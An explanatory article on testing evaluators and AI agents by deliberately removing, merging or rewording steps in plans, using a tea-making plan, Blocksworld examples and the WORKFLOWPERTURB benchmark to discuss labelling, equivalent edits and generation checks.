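# Testing AI agent plans by removing, compressing and rephrasing their steps

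## What a plan perturbation test is

A plan perturbation test checks a system that reads plans by giving it a plan with known damage. The plans are step-by-step instructions that AI agents write or follow. An agent is a language model that can act (run commands, call other programs, use a website) as well as produce text. The tester takes an approved plan, then deletes, merges or rewords some of its steps and observes how the system responds. The tester therefore knows where the damage is and how many steps it affects, which is seldom true of mistakes that occur in plans naturally.

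Teams that generate plans automatically run these tests to find out whether they can trust the software that scores the plans. Researchers who study agents run them to find out whether an agent uses the plan it was given or does what it would have done anyway.

### Plans, trajectories and graphs

A plan is a set of steps for reaching a goal, written before the work starts. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair reported bugs in software projects. The usual plan for that job has four phases: find the relevant files, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The plan is part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task, but nothing forces the model to follow it. The model chooses each action based on what is in its context at that point, which in a long job includes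 error messages, file contents and its own earlier reasoning, so the action may not match the plan.

The executor is the model or agent that carries out a plan. The trajectory is the record of what it did, including its actions, its tool calls and the observations that came back. The trajectory can differ greatly from the plan. In one run that Liu and colleagues describe, the agent read some files, patched the code and submitted its work without testing before or after the patch, which failed. In another, the agent covered all four phases but spent its first four steps trying to reproduce the bug before it had looked through the code. A perturbation test edits the plan. The tester may measure the trajectory afterwards if the plan is run, but many of these tests don't involve running it.

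A numbered list puts a plan's steps in a single order, which is often stricter than the job requires. In *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024) therefore write plans as graphs, which they call workflows. Each node is a step written in plain language. A link from one node to another means the second step must come after the first, and the links never form a loop. Two extra nodes, START and END, mark where the plan begins and ends.

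Take a plan for making tea:

1. Fill the kettle.
2. Boil the water.
3. Put a tea bag in the mug.
4. Pour the water into the mug.
5. Wait four minutes.
6. Take out the tea bag.

As a graph, this plan has one branch from START through steps 1 and 2, and another from START to step 3. The branches meet at step 4, and from there the plan is a straight line to END. The tea bag can go into the mug at any point before the pouring, so the steps can be done in three different orders, but the list shows only one. Software that compared lists line by line would wrongly mark down a plan that starts with the tea bag.

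### Three edits to one plan

The table applies each of the three edits to the tea plan.

| Original | One step removed | Two steps merged | Two steps reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the kettle | Fill the kettle | Fill the kettle and boil the water | Fill the kettle |
| Boil the water | | | Bring the water to the boil |
| Put a tea bag in the mug | Put a tea bag in the mug | Put a tea bag in the mug | Put a tea bag in the mug |
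| Pour the water into the mug | Pour the water into the mug | Pour the water into the mug | Pour the water into the mug |
| Wait four minutes | Wait four minutes | Wait four minutes | Let the tea steep for four minutes |
| Take out the tea bag | Take out the tea bag | Take out the tea bag | Take out the tea bag |

Step removal leaves a plan that still reads smoothly. If the tester removes the boiling step between "fill the kettle" and "pour the water", anyone who follows the plan makes tea with cold water. Step compression merges steps into fewer, broader ones and is meant to keep every action. Rephrasing changes only the text inside two nodes and leaves the graph the same.

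Here, removal and compression both produce a graph of five steps linked in the same way. A measure based only on the graph's shape would give both plans the same score, even though only one of them would produce tea.

The number of edited steps is also a poor guide to harm. Deleting "boil the water" ruins the drink, while deleting "wait four minutes" only makes it weak, yet each deletion removes one step in six. Researchers call the share of steps edited the "severity" of the edit, though it doesn't measure harm. Whether a goal needs a given step is a separate question with its own formal tests.

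### The problem at Microsoft

These three edits came out of a practical difficulty with troubleshooting guides, the documents engineers often follow to decide what to check and try when a cloud service slows down or fails. In 2024, Pedro Las-Casas and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a system to automate these guides. According to their paper, *LLexus*, the guides tend to be long and uneven in quality, and they rely on knowledge that the team has never written down.

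*WORKFLOWPERTURB* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes lessons from more than two years of running LLEXUS. The group includes the system's original developers. LLEXUS does its expensive reasoning once, before any incident. A series of language-model agents selects the tools, extracts the structure of the guide, fills in each step and validates the result. This produces a workflow graph in which some nodes call a fixed tool and others leave a narrow judgment to a model. An engineer reviews the graph, the team stores it alongside its guide, and the system runs it repeatedly on live incidents. This saves money, but any flaw the reviewer misses remains in the graph for every later incident.

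Once a workflow is approved, LLEXUS does not reliably produce the same one again. Language model output is partly random, so rerunning the same guide can produce a workflow with a different structure. Switching to a newer model also changes the steps, and the team cannot always avoid switching because providers retire old models. Changes to an agent's prompts, its list of tools or the code that connects the agents also alter which steps appear and in what order. Each time, somebody must compare the new workflow with the approved one (the reference plan) and decide whether it does the same job or would eventually cause an outage.

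Reading every pair by hand takes too long, but Kanda and colleagues found automatic scores hard to interpret. They point out that a fall from 0.90 to 0.84 could reflect harmless rephrasing or the loss of a step on which others depend. So they took the three kinds of deviation that had kept recurring in LLEXUS and introduced them deliberately, in graded amounts, into 4,973 workflows from the public collection of Qiao and colleagues. Because the damage is known in advance, a team can see what score each amount produces.

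The choice of these three patterns is based on the operators' experience. The paper doesn't report how often each one occurred at Microsoft, and the damaged workflows are not LLEXUS workflows. Still, the underlying problem is not limited to one company's system. In *StepFly*, Mao (2025) examined 92 real troubleshooting guides and then built a system that also extracts an execution graph from each guide ahead of time. Anyone who regenerates such graphs has to compare the new ones with the old.

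### The logic of the test

A content-changing edit removes something the goal requires, and a sound evaluator should lower the plan's score. A meaning-preserving edit changes only the wording, so the score should stay the same. The test needs both kinds of edit because a useless metric can do perfectly on one kind alone. A metric that gives every plan full marks would pass every rewording test, and one that gives full marks only to identical text would catch every deletion.

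A damaged plan's score is also hard to interpret on its own. If a judge gives 0.6 to the tea plan without its boiling step, the tester needs the same judge's score for the intact plan to see whether removing the step changed the score. The usual design is therefore a paired comparison of each damaged plan with its original.

Compression fits the logic less well. The merged tea plan contains every action, so a person could follow it just as well. Kanda and colleagues still count compression as damage because, in the workflows they have in mind, each step should correspond to one tool call, and a merged step breaks that rule. Both views seem defensible, and which one is right depends on who or what will carry out the plan.

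An agent may also carry out a step that its plan leaves out. Suppose an agent receives the plan with no boiling step and boils the water anyway. It has made good tea but departed from its instructions. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the tester is testing the quality of the tea or obedience to the plan. In either case, the tester cannot interpret the result without knowing the agent's default behaviour, meaning what it does when it has no plan.

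Testing by deliberate damage is much older than language models. In mutation testing, software testers seed small faults into a working program, such as changing an "and" to an "or", and count how many of the faulty copies their tests catch. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the method to a student paper of 1971. Some altered copies behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them. Mutation testers call these equivalent mutants and consider them a nuisance, but plan testers create them on purpose when they reword a plan. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) tested metrics that score machine-written text in a similar way, using some edits that should lower a score and others, labelled "invariant", that should not. In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought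 Reasoning*, cut short, planted mistakes in and paraphrased the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) takes a changed answer to mean that the model was not ignoring the reasoning. In the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

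### Four possible subjects

"The model coped with the missing step" can mean quite different things, depending on what the tester was testing.

A test can give the perturbed plan to an automatic metric, a judge or an executor. An automatic metric is a fixed formula that takes two plans and returns a number. Some metrics count the word sequences that the two plans share, and others match up their graphs. A judge is a language model that receives the task, the reference plan, the candidate plan and a marking scheme, and returns a grade. An executor has to act on the perturbed plan, usually without seeing the reference plan.

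The fourth is a model that must continue from its own reasoning after someone has altered it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which a model has written that a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more and so has 8, and the tester changes the line so that she buys 7 and has 12. The model may carry on with 8 apples, object that the problem says 3 and correct the total, or accept the 12 and build on it. The first two reactions both lead to the right answer, but only the second shows any sign that the model noticed the change.

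Results about one of these subjects do not transfer to the others. The metric and the judge are the easiest pair to compare, because Kanda and colleagues gave both the same plans. With half of the steps reworded, BLEU, a metric that counts shared word sequences, averaged 0.50 out of 1, while the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 0.99. Someone who had tested only BLEU would conclude that the rewording had badly damaged the plans.

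The gap between judge and executor is wider, because the judge can find a missing step by comparison, while the executor has only its own knowledge of the job. When Liu and colleagues removed the bug-reproduction phase from the plan, two of their four models kept reproducing bugs, apparently out of habit from training, yet fixed notably fewer bugs than they had with the full plan. A judge could have identified the missing phase without predicting either result. No one can yet treat a low score on the Microsoft benchmark as a forecast of a failed run either, because the workflows come from too many domains for one test environment to execute them all, and Kanda and colleagues did not try to link scores to execution.

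Noticing damage and recovering from it also seem to be separate abilities. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four openly available models that someone might have edited their reasoning, then asked whether anyone had. Half of the samples were edited, so guessing would score 50%. Even when the second half of the reasoning had been removed, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than guessing. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had nine models continue from damaged versions of their own reasoning, and the models mostly recovered and reached the right answer. The two experiments used different models and mostly different edits, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they still give reason not to infer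 poor recovery from poor detection.

Wording can affect a model in the middle of a problem, even though evaluators assume it should not matter. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrased reasoning gave nearly the same accuracy as the original. von Recum and colleagues, working with newer models trained to reason at length, found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy. It kept the content but tended to strip out remarks such as "wait" and "let me check", which often come just before a model corrects itself.

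Findings about edited reasoning may also not apply to edited plans, because a plan step is an instruction that nobody has acted on yet. If "Boil the water" is removed from a plan, the executor has to supply it. A line of reasoning records work that the model has already done, and a later line may well repeat the result.

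## Deciding which steps and wordings should matter

A perturbation test only works if the tester knows which edits a sound judge should react to. Deleting "boil the water" from the tea plan should clearly lower the score. But suppose the plan had a seventh step, "dry the spoon", and the tester deleted that instead. A judge that still gives full marks may have missed the deletion, or may have noticed it and correctly treated it as irrelevant to the tea, and the score doesn't show which. A tester who decides what the score should have been after seeing it can justify passing or failing any judge, so the tester has to write down the expected reaction to each edit before running the test.

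Deciding which steps and wordings should matter means identifying the plan's functional content, the parts whose change alters whether or how someone can reach the goal. People usually judge this by reading the plan. Classical planning, a branch of AI in which programs find sequences of actions in a fully described world, has an exact definition, which helps identify a mistake that people can easily make when judging by hand.

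### Which steps can go

Classical planning represents the world as a list of facts. Every action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

*Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) defines when a step is unnecessary. A plan reduction is a valid plan made by deleting any number of actions from the original plan and keeping the rest in order. A plan is perfectly justified if it has no shorter reduction, meaning that no set of actions can be removed without making the plan invalid.

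Their running example is Blocksworld, a standard toy problem in which a mechanical arm moves blocks. The arm holds one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. Four blocks, A to D, start on the table, and the goal is to have B on A. The plan below combines several of their examples.

| Step | Preconditions | Effects | Result of deleting this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
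| 1. Pick up C | C is on the table and clear; arm is empty | Arm holds C | Step 2 fails, because the arm isn't holding C |
| 2. Put down C | Arm holds C | C is on the table; arm is empty | Step 3 fails, because the arm is full |
| 3. Pick up B | B is on the table and clear; arm is empty | Arm holds B | Step 4 fails, because the arm isn't holding B |
| 4. Stack B on A | Arm holds B; A is clear | B is on A; arm is empty | B never gets onto A |
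| 5. Pick up D | D is on the table and clear; arm is empty | Arm holds D | The plan still works |

The plan needs step 4 but not step 5. Deleting only step 1 or only step 2 breaks the plan. If the tester deletes both, the arm never touches C and the plan still works. A tester who deleted one step at a time would therefore conclude that four of the five steps were necessary, when the goal needs only two.

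Deleting steps one at a time can also make them look more expendable than they are. If a plan saves a file to two disks and the goal is to have at least one copy, the plan can drop either save, but not both. So a tester can't work out the label for a joint deletion by combining the labels for single ones, which matters because the heavier settings in a perturbation test delete several steps at once.

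Checking every combination of steps takes much more work as plans get longer. A plan of six steps, the median length in the collection that Kanda and colleagues used, has 63 sets of steps to try deleting. Their longest workflow, with 41 steps, has more than two trillion such sets. Salerno and colleagues report that deciding whether a plan is perfectly justified is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every plan as plans get longer. This hardly matters for a six-step plan, since a computer could try all 63 sets almost instantly if somebody had written down the preconditions and effects, but usually nobody has.

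Workflow graphs are even harder because they leave some steps unordered. After the tester deletes a step, the remaining steps may work in some orders and fail in others, and adding an ordering link might fix the plan. Olz and Bercher (2019) showed in *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans* that deciding whether such a fix exists is NP-complete, even when only one step has been deleted.

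In an ordered list, a tester can look for unnecessary steps without trying every combination. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of planning questions for language models, includes questions about whether a single action or two consecutive actions can be removed, which a program can check quickly. This check would catch the detour with C, but not if other steps came between picking C up and putting it down. In another method that Salerno and colleagues describe, the tester deletes one step, then goes through the rest of the plan in order and deletes any step that has become impossible. If the remaining steps still reach the goal, all the deleted steps can be left out. For example, deleting "pick up C" makes "put down C" impossible, because the arm isn't holding C, so the tester deletes that too. "Pick up B" is still possible, because the arm was empty from the start, so it stays.

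A tester who needs only some of the steps that are certainly necessary can find them by working backwards from the goal. Only step 4 puts B on A, so step 4 has to stay. Step 4 requires the arm to hold B, and only step 3 brings that about, so step 3 has to stay too. Step 3 requires an empty arm, but the arm was empty to begin with, so this gives no reason to keep step 2. *Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2023) uses a refined version of this reasoning to find plan action landmarks, which are steps that every reduction of the plan must contain. The method is fast, but the number of landmarks it finds varies widely. In one family of problems, it proved every step necessary in some plans of more than 4,000 actions. In another, it found only five landmarks in plans of more than 2,000 actions. A step that the method doesn't find may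 still be necessary, so the tester should treat it as undecided.

Plans written by software often contain unnecessary steps. Of the 700 machine-made plans in that 2023 study, 283 contained steps whose removal lowered the plan's total cost. The 2025 paper gives extreme cases in which at least half of a planner's actions were redundant. A troubleshooting guide that an engineer has reviewed may well contain fewer unnecessary steps, but it could still contain some.

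Here, a step is "necessary" if an executor that follows the rest of the plan and adds nothing cannot reach the goal. Some real operators work this way. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) gives the example of space missions, where operators may prefer to skip tasks in an approved command sequence rather than upload a new, unverified one. A language-model agent, however, can restore the missing step or take another route. A judge should therefore mark down a plan that lacks a formally necessary step, even though an agent given that plan may still succeed.

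### Harmless deletions and equivalent mutants

Software testers have dealt for decades with equivalent mutants, which are edits to a program that don't change its behavior. Deleting "pick up D" from the block plan is an equivalent edit to a plan.

The parallel is slightly loose, because the deletion leaves the arm empty instead of holding D. This is harmless only because the goal doesn't include the state of the arm. If the next job needed D in the arm, the same deletion would do damage. Before labelling any step, a tester therefore needs to write down the full goal, including whatever the people who run the plan care about after it finishes.

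The mutation score is the number of mutants that the tests catch, or "kill", divided by the number of non-equivalent mutants. If testers leave equivalent mutants in the denominator, even a perfect set of tests can't reach 100%. According to Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, earlier studies put equivalent mutants at between 4% and 39% of all mutants.

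In tests of plans, counting every deletion as an error can rank a worse judge above a better one. Say a tester deletes one step from each of 100 plans, and 20 of the deletions are harmless. A perfect judge flags only the other 80 plans, so the tester records a detection rate of 80%. A crude judge that flags any plan shorter than its reference scores 100%. If the tester had separated out the harmless deletions first, both judges would have caught 80 out of 80 harmful ones, and the crude judge would also have had 20 false alarms.

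Finding the harmless edits is hard in software too. *Learning from Mutants* (2026) notes that whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program is undecidable in general, so no procedure can decide this for every program. Classical plans are easier, since trying every set of deletions always gives an answer eventually. Plans in plain English can't be checked this way because their steps aren't formally defined.

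Experience with code gives reason to doubt that a language model can reliably decide which plan edits should matter. In *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025), a language model flagged mutants as equivalent while it was writing tests. The full set of generated tests then killed 599 of the flagged mutants and left 742 alive. About 45% of the labels were therefore wrong, and others may have been too, since better tests might kill some of the surviving mutants. Shu and colleagues got better results from models they had trained on labelled examples than from models they had only prompted. None of the plan tests described here has a comparably large set of labelled plan edits to train on.

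*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes how Meta keeps equivalent mutants away from its engineers. Engineers there see only the tests that kill a mutant, and a mutant that some test has killed can't be equivalent. Plan testers could similarly keep only the deletions that they have seen break a run. They would lose some harmful deletions, but the ones they kept would be correctly labeled harmful.

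### A grid for sorting edits

Whether an edit changes the content is a separate question from what kind of edit it is. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical exam questions and language models' reasoning about them. They tagged each type of edit as either "destructive" (content-changing) or "preserving" (meaning-preserving), and also as either structural (altering how the text is put together) or surface (altering the words within the same structure).

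Here is the grid with edits to the tea plan.

| | Structural | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| **Content-changing** | Delete "boil the water" | Change "wait four minutes" to "wait forty minutes" |
| **Meaning-preserving** | Put the tea bag in the mug before filling the kettle | Change "boil the water" to "bring the water to the boil" |

Removing a step belongs in the structural column. It changes the plan's content if the goal needs the step and preserves its meaning if the step was redundant. Rephrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so it goes in the bottom right-hand cell, but it moves up to the content-changing row if the new wording alters a number, a condition or a name that the executor relies on. Compressing steps is also structural, and whether it changes the content depends on who will carry out the plan.

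The grid also reveals a weakness in the obvious test design. If all the content-changing edits are deletions and all the meaning-preserving ones are rewordings, the two questions always have the same answer. A metric that only counted steps would pass, because the count falls exactly when the content changes. To catch that metric, the tester needs edits from the other two cells, such as a harmless change of order and a harmful change of a single word. Xu and colleagues used edits from all four cells. Their harmful surface edits included reversing a negation, and one of their harmless structural edits turned "X and Y" into "Y and X".

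Two clinicians checked the tags. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 1.00 for destructive versus preserving and 0.81 for structural versus surface. That is reassuring for medical text, but in plans each edit needs its own tag, because the same type of edit can be harmless in one place and destructive in another. Xu and colleagues tagged swapping two neighbouring steps of reasoning as destructive, which seems reasonable for an argument. In the tea plan, swapping "boil the water" with "put a tea bag in the mug" makes no difference, while swapping "boil the water" with "fill the kettle" could ruin the kettle.

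The tester must also specify which output should react to an edit. For Xu and colleagues, "destructive" means that the edit changes clinical evidence that sound reasoning should take into account, and the correct answer may well stay the same. The clinicians judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of the 197 edited questions they reviewed. A tester who expected every destructive edit to change the answer would have marked models wrong for keeping a defensible one. Likewise, removing the boiling step should lower a judge's score, but a good executor may boil the water anyway, so the tester should write down the expected reaction for each.

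### Merged steps, renamed tools and dropped checks

Some edits don't fit neatly into a cell, and compression is the most contentious. Classical planning at least gives an exact account of a merge that loses nothing. If action *a* comes directly before action *b*, Salerno and colleagues define the preconditions of the merged action as

pre(*ab*) = pre(*a*) ∪ (pre(*b*) \ eff(*a*))

The merged action needs everything *a* needs, plus whatever *b* needs that *a* doesn't supply. Its effects are those of *b*, together with any effects of *a* that *b* doesn't overwrite. For example, merging "pick up B" with "stack B on A" gives an action that needs an empty arm, a clear B on the table and a clear A, and leaves B on A with the arm empty. The record no longer shows the arm holding B, but nothing outside the merged action depended on that.

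Two steps shouldn't be merged if another step has to happen between them. In *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*, Noor and Siddiqui (2026) apply this rule when they group actions into blocks. If one action in a block must come before another, no action outside the block can be required between them. "Put a tea bag in the mug and take it out again" breaks the rule because the water has to be poured and the tea left to steep in between. Someone following the merged step would end up with plain hot water, but the step would still pass a checklist of actions because it mentions both.

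A merge that passes these tests may still break the rule of one tool call per step, which is why Kanda and colleagues set target scores in advance that fall as more steps are merged. The same merge changes a plan's content for their workflows but preserves its meaning for a person, so the tester has to first state which of the two will execute the plan, and should avoid pooling results across them.

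A language model asked to merge steps can delete an action instead. When Kanda and colleagues inspected some of their compressed workflows by hand, they found one that kept the instruction to print a shipping label but lost the instruction to send the package or drop it off at UPS. Each edit should be classified by what happened to the actions, regardless of what the model was asked to do.

Rephrasing a plan can break it if the new wording changes the name of a tool. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk with seven tools, including one called `check_eligibility`. A paraphrase that changed this to `verify_eligibility` would read naturally but name a tool that the desk doesn't have. An agent might guess which tool was meant, but a program that matches names exactly would stop. Mohammadi planted a similar fault, in which the agent looks up the policy for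 an invented product code. The lookup failed every time, but the customer still got the right refund or referral because the later steps used correct information.

Tool names, product codes, file paths and numbers should normally stay fixed while the rest of a sentence changes. But changing one of these strings isn't always a fault. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models understand everyday procedures, discusses a plan for finding out how long a Linux computer has been running. The reference plan uses the command `uptime -p`, and a model's plan used plain `uptime`. The judge accepted the model's version because the flag only changes the format of the output. That is right for somebody reading the screen, but might be wrong for a script that expects the `-p` format.

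Dropped checks are the most troublesome case. At Mohammadi's support desk, an agent is supposed to confirm that an order is eligible before refunding it. Mohammadi removed that check from correct runs and had the agent refund the full order total. The refund was correct when the customer was owed the full price but too large when a restocking fee applied, so the damage from the same deletion depended entirely on the order.

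Mohammadi deliberately designed the desk's refund tool to pay out whether or not anyone has checked, as a real payment system would. Separate rules determine whether the agent followed procedure. A tester who looks only at refunds will call the missing check harmless on every full-price order, while one who looks at the procedure will call it a fault every time. Either standard can be sensible, but the tester has to choose one before seeing the results.

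Classical planning is little help in deciding which checks matter. It assumes that the planner knows the starting state and that actions always work, so an action that only observes something can always be removed. Perfect justification, strictly applied, would remove every inspection and confirmation that the designer hadn't made a precondition of a later step. Richer kinds of planning handle checks better. In an example from *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws*, the plan first checks whether something is open, closed or locked, and flips the lock only if it is closed. The executor needs the check to choose a branch, even though the check changes nothing in the world.

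Ordinary plans also contain small branches like this. Kanda and colleagues' example workflow for putting away a kettle includes the step "open storage if necessary". Deleting that step matters for a closed cupboard but not for an open shelf. A practical solution is to label the edit together with the situation, so that the judge must react when the cupboard is closed and must not react when it is open. If the judge sees only the plan and isn't told which situation applies, it is reasonable to expect it to mark the plan down, because the plan would fail in a foreseeable case.

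### When nobody has a formal model

Most agent plans come without preconditions and effects, so testers have to get their labels by asking people, running the plans, or using dependencies that somebody has already stated.

Asking people is the most flexible option. For *Are All Steps Equally Important?* (2022), three trained research assistants marked steps as essential or non-essential to a goal. Of the 1,515 goal-step pairs kept, 397 (about 26%) were labeled non-essential. If a tester deleted steps from similar material at random and called every deletion harmful, roughly a quarter of the labels would be wrong. The assistants' agreement was decent, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.611, but they still disagreed on plenty of steps.

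Rahmani and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1 remove unnecessary steps, such as encouragements and optional variations, from thousands of procedures on the how-to site wikiHow. Human annotators judged 81.5% of a sample of 200 cleaned-up procedures correct by majority vote. Although experts had co-written almost all of the source articles, nearly one in five of these procedures had something wrong before any tester damaged them.

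In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) ask a narrower question that may help: does a procedure contain a "critical failure", an error bad enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable? In one of their examples, the owner of a share in an apartment must give the co-owners 30 days to buy it before selling to anyone else. A plan that omits the wait has a critical failure, even though waiting hardly looks like an action. In another example, a plan for making a terracotta pot as a gift puts a different message on the pot than the reference does, which is not a critical failure. Chang and colleagues concede that what counts as critical is "inherently subjective" when nobody can carry out the procedure.

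Labellers also need practice. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026), which produced videos of people making deliberate errors in everyday procedures, ran a pilot round and then rewrote its guidelines, partly to clarify where harmless variation ends and procedural error begins. Plan testers should expect to do the same. Asking labellers about combinations of steps would also help, since considering steps one at a time can lead to the mistake that the block plan illustrates.

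Running the plan with a step deleted gives evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, but a failure shows more than a success. If a simple program follows the plan literally and fails where it used to succeed, the deleted step was needed in that situation. If the run succeeds, the step might still matter in another situation, as with the refund check. Success is even weaker evidence with language-model agents, because they fill gaps. Two of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested kept reproducing bugs after that phase was removed from their plan. An agent's success may therefore show only that it didn't need to be told to do the step. Agents also fail by chance, so a single failure proves little without repeated runs of the intact plan for comparison. Some plans are also impractical to run as a test, such as selling a flat to find out whether the 30-day wait was necessary.

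The easiest option is to use dependencies that are already there, such as the links in a workflow graph. But a step can be unnecessary even if it feeds a later step that feeds the goal. In the block plan, for example, "pick up C" makes "put down C" possible, which frees the arm for "pick up B", so an unbroken chain connects the useless detour to the goal. Many workflow graphs contain even less information, because their links record the order of steps but not the reason for it.

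Stated orders can also be too strict. Mohammadi wrote a rule requiring the support desk's tools to appear in a set sequence. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool and raised no false alarms on the correct runs, which all came from one fixed script. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs by a real agent that had passed the desk's other rules. A label based on that sequence would have counted those 27 runs as faulty for doing the job in a different order.

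These methods fail in different ways, so their agreement is some evidence that a label is right. If trained labellers call a step essential and a literal program can't reach the goal without it, deleting that step is a good candidate for "must react". When labellers disagree, or a run succeeds where they predicted failure, the tester should use a third label, "undecided", and leave those edits out of the score. Forcing them into one of the other groups makes the test bigger, but the score then partly reflects the tester's guesses.

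## Producing the damaged plans and checking them

A label is useful only if the damaged plan contains the edit it describes. A tester who asks a language model to delete one step may get a plan with two steps missing, or one step missing and three others reworded. Kanda and colleagues faced this problem across 44,757 variants. They made nine damaged versions of each of 4,973 reference plans, one for every combination of three edits (removal, compression and rephrasing) and three severities (10%, 30% and 50%). Language models made nearly all the edits, and automatic checks did most of the verification.

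### Where the reference plans came from

The reference plans come from the training portion of the collection that Qiao and colleagues built. Kanda and colleagues kept only plans with at least five steps, so that there would be enough to damage. This ruled out nearly three quarters of the 18,679 training plans. The remaining plans are still short: 3,842 have five to seven steps, 1,109 have eight to fifteen, and only 22 have sixteen or more. Most are chains with no branches.

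Some of these "approved" plans may have had a missing or misplaced step before they were deliberately damaged, because Qiao and colleagues only filtered them automatically. GPT-4 wrote the links between steps in all of the plans and the text of the steps in many. For tasks that involve calling functions, the researchers used each step as a search query and discarded the task if the search returned the wrong function. They also discarded plans whose links contradicted the order of their steps. Five volunteers checked the test portion by hand, but the damaged plans come from the training portion, which the volunteers did not check.

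Flaws already in the reference plan hardly matter for a metric that only measures how far a damaged plan differs from it. They matter more for judges and executors, which use outside knowledge and may react to those flaws.

The collection also has no way to mark a step as optional, because Qiao and colleagues assume that an executor must complete every step. But some steps are optional in some situations, such as "open storage if necessary" in the kettle plan.

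### Asking a model to make the edits

To produce each variant, Kanda and colleagues gave a model (initially GPT-4o) a worked example, the plan to edit and a short instruction. For removal, the instruction was to remove exactly N steps, a number worked out beforehand, and return the plan in the same format.

Models tend to imitate the worked examples they are given. In the removal example, the seven-step kettle plan appears to lose its last step, "put kettle in/on storage", so the shortened plan ends with the storage open and the kettle not put away. A model that copied this pattern would delete final steps more often than chance, and the final step is often the one that achieves the goal.

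The compression example is a five-step plan for making coffee. The model is told to compress two steps and returns a three-step plan. The first step combines finding the mug and picking it up, the second is the unchanged walk to the coffee machine, and the third combines putting the mug in position and starting the machine.

"Compress two steps" means "end up with two fewer steps". The model merged four of the original five steps, although the instruction mentions only two. The severity figure for compression therefore counts the steps that disappear and understates how much of the plan the model rewrote.

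The rephrasing example uses a four-step plan for watching the news. "Find the remote control" becomes "locate the remote control device", and "select the news channel" becomes "switch to the news channel". The other two steps are unchanged.

Kanda and colleagues do not make clear how the deleted steps were chosen. They describe the deletions as random in one place and as affecting consecutive steps in another, while the prompt leaves the choice to the model. These are different tests, because deleting two consecutive steps can remove a whole stage of a job, such as filling the kettle and boiling the water, while deleting two scattered steps leaves part of each stage in place. A language model asked to pick some steps is also unlikely to pick them at random.

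A tester who wants random deletions should have a program draw the step numbers. The program could also delete each chosen step and link the steps before it to the steps after it, without miscounting or rewording anything. The tester needs a writer only to merge or rephrase steps.

### Counting the steps and trying again

The automatic check for removal and compression counts steps. For example, a ten-step plan with 10% removed must have exactly nine steps left. For rephrasing, it confirms that exactly the intended number of steps changed. The table shows how the variants fared at each stage of checking.

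| | Removal | Compression | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants | 14,919 | 14,919 | 14,919 |
| Failed the first automatic check | 2,634 (17.7%) | 4,106 (27.5%) | 6,673 (44.7%) |
| Needed special handling after the retries | 4 | 21 | 200 |
| Flagged for a wrong step count in the final set | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Failed inspection by hand | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Rephrasing failed the check most often, even though it looks like the mildest edit. This is probably because the model has to reword some steps while copying all the others exactly, and a single unrequested improvement fails the check.

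When a variant failed, the system included the error in the next prompt, for example that the plan had eight steps instead of nine. Each model got up to three such retries before the job passed to a stronger one, first GPT-4.1 and then o3-mini.

Kanda and colleagues corrected four removals by hand. They generated 21 compressions through OpenAI's own service because a content filter on Microsoft's cloud service had blocked them. For the last 200 or so rephrasings, a program picked the steps at random, a model reworded each one in a separate call, and the program put the plan back together with its links unchanged. The team found this more reliable than having a model edit the whole plan at once. It is probably a better starting point for other testers too, since the model can't alter the steps that are meant to stay the same.

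The retry loop is weak because it enforces only the number of steps. If a compressed plan comes back with one step too many, the model can merge two steps properly or drop one, and the plan will pass either way. Removing two steps and compressing by two steps produce plans of the same length, so counting steps can't distinguish them.

### What the checks missed

A recount of the finished collection flagged 175 variants, about 0.4% of the total. Nearly all the faulty removals and all the faulty compressions had one step too many, so they were milder than intended. If the model was supposed to delete only one step, the plan may not have lost anything. Of the 25 flagged rephrasings, 18 come from six reference plans whose recorded length was wrong. Kanda and colleagues kept all 175 variants and marked them. Excluding them changes no average score by more than 0.0022, so miscounting isn't a serious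 problem for results averaged over the collection.

Lost actions are a bigger worry. The team inspected 90 variants by hand, ten for each combination of edit and severity, and 89 passed. The one that failed was the 50% severity compression that lost the shipping step. It had the right number of steps and had passed the automatic checks, but it was effectively a removal labeled as a compression.

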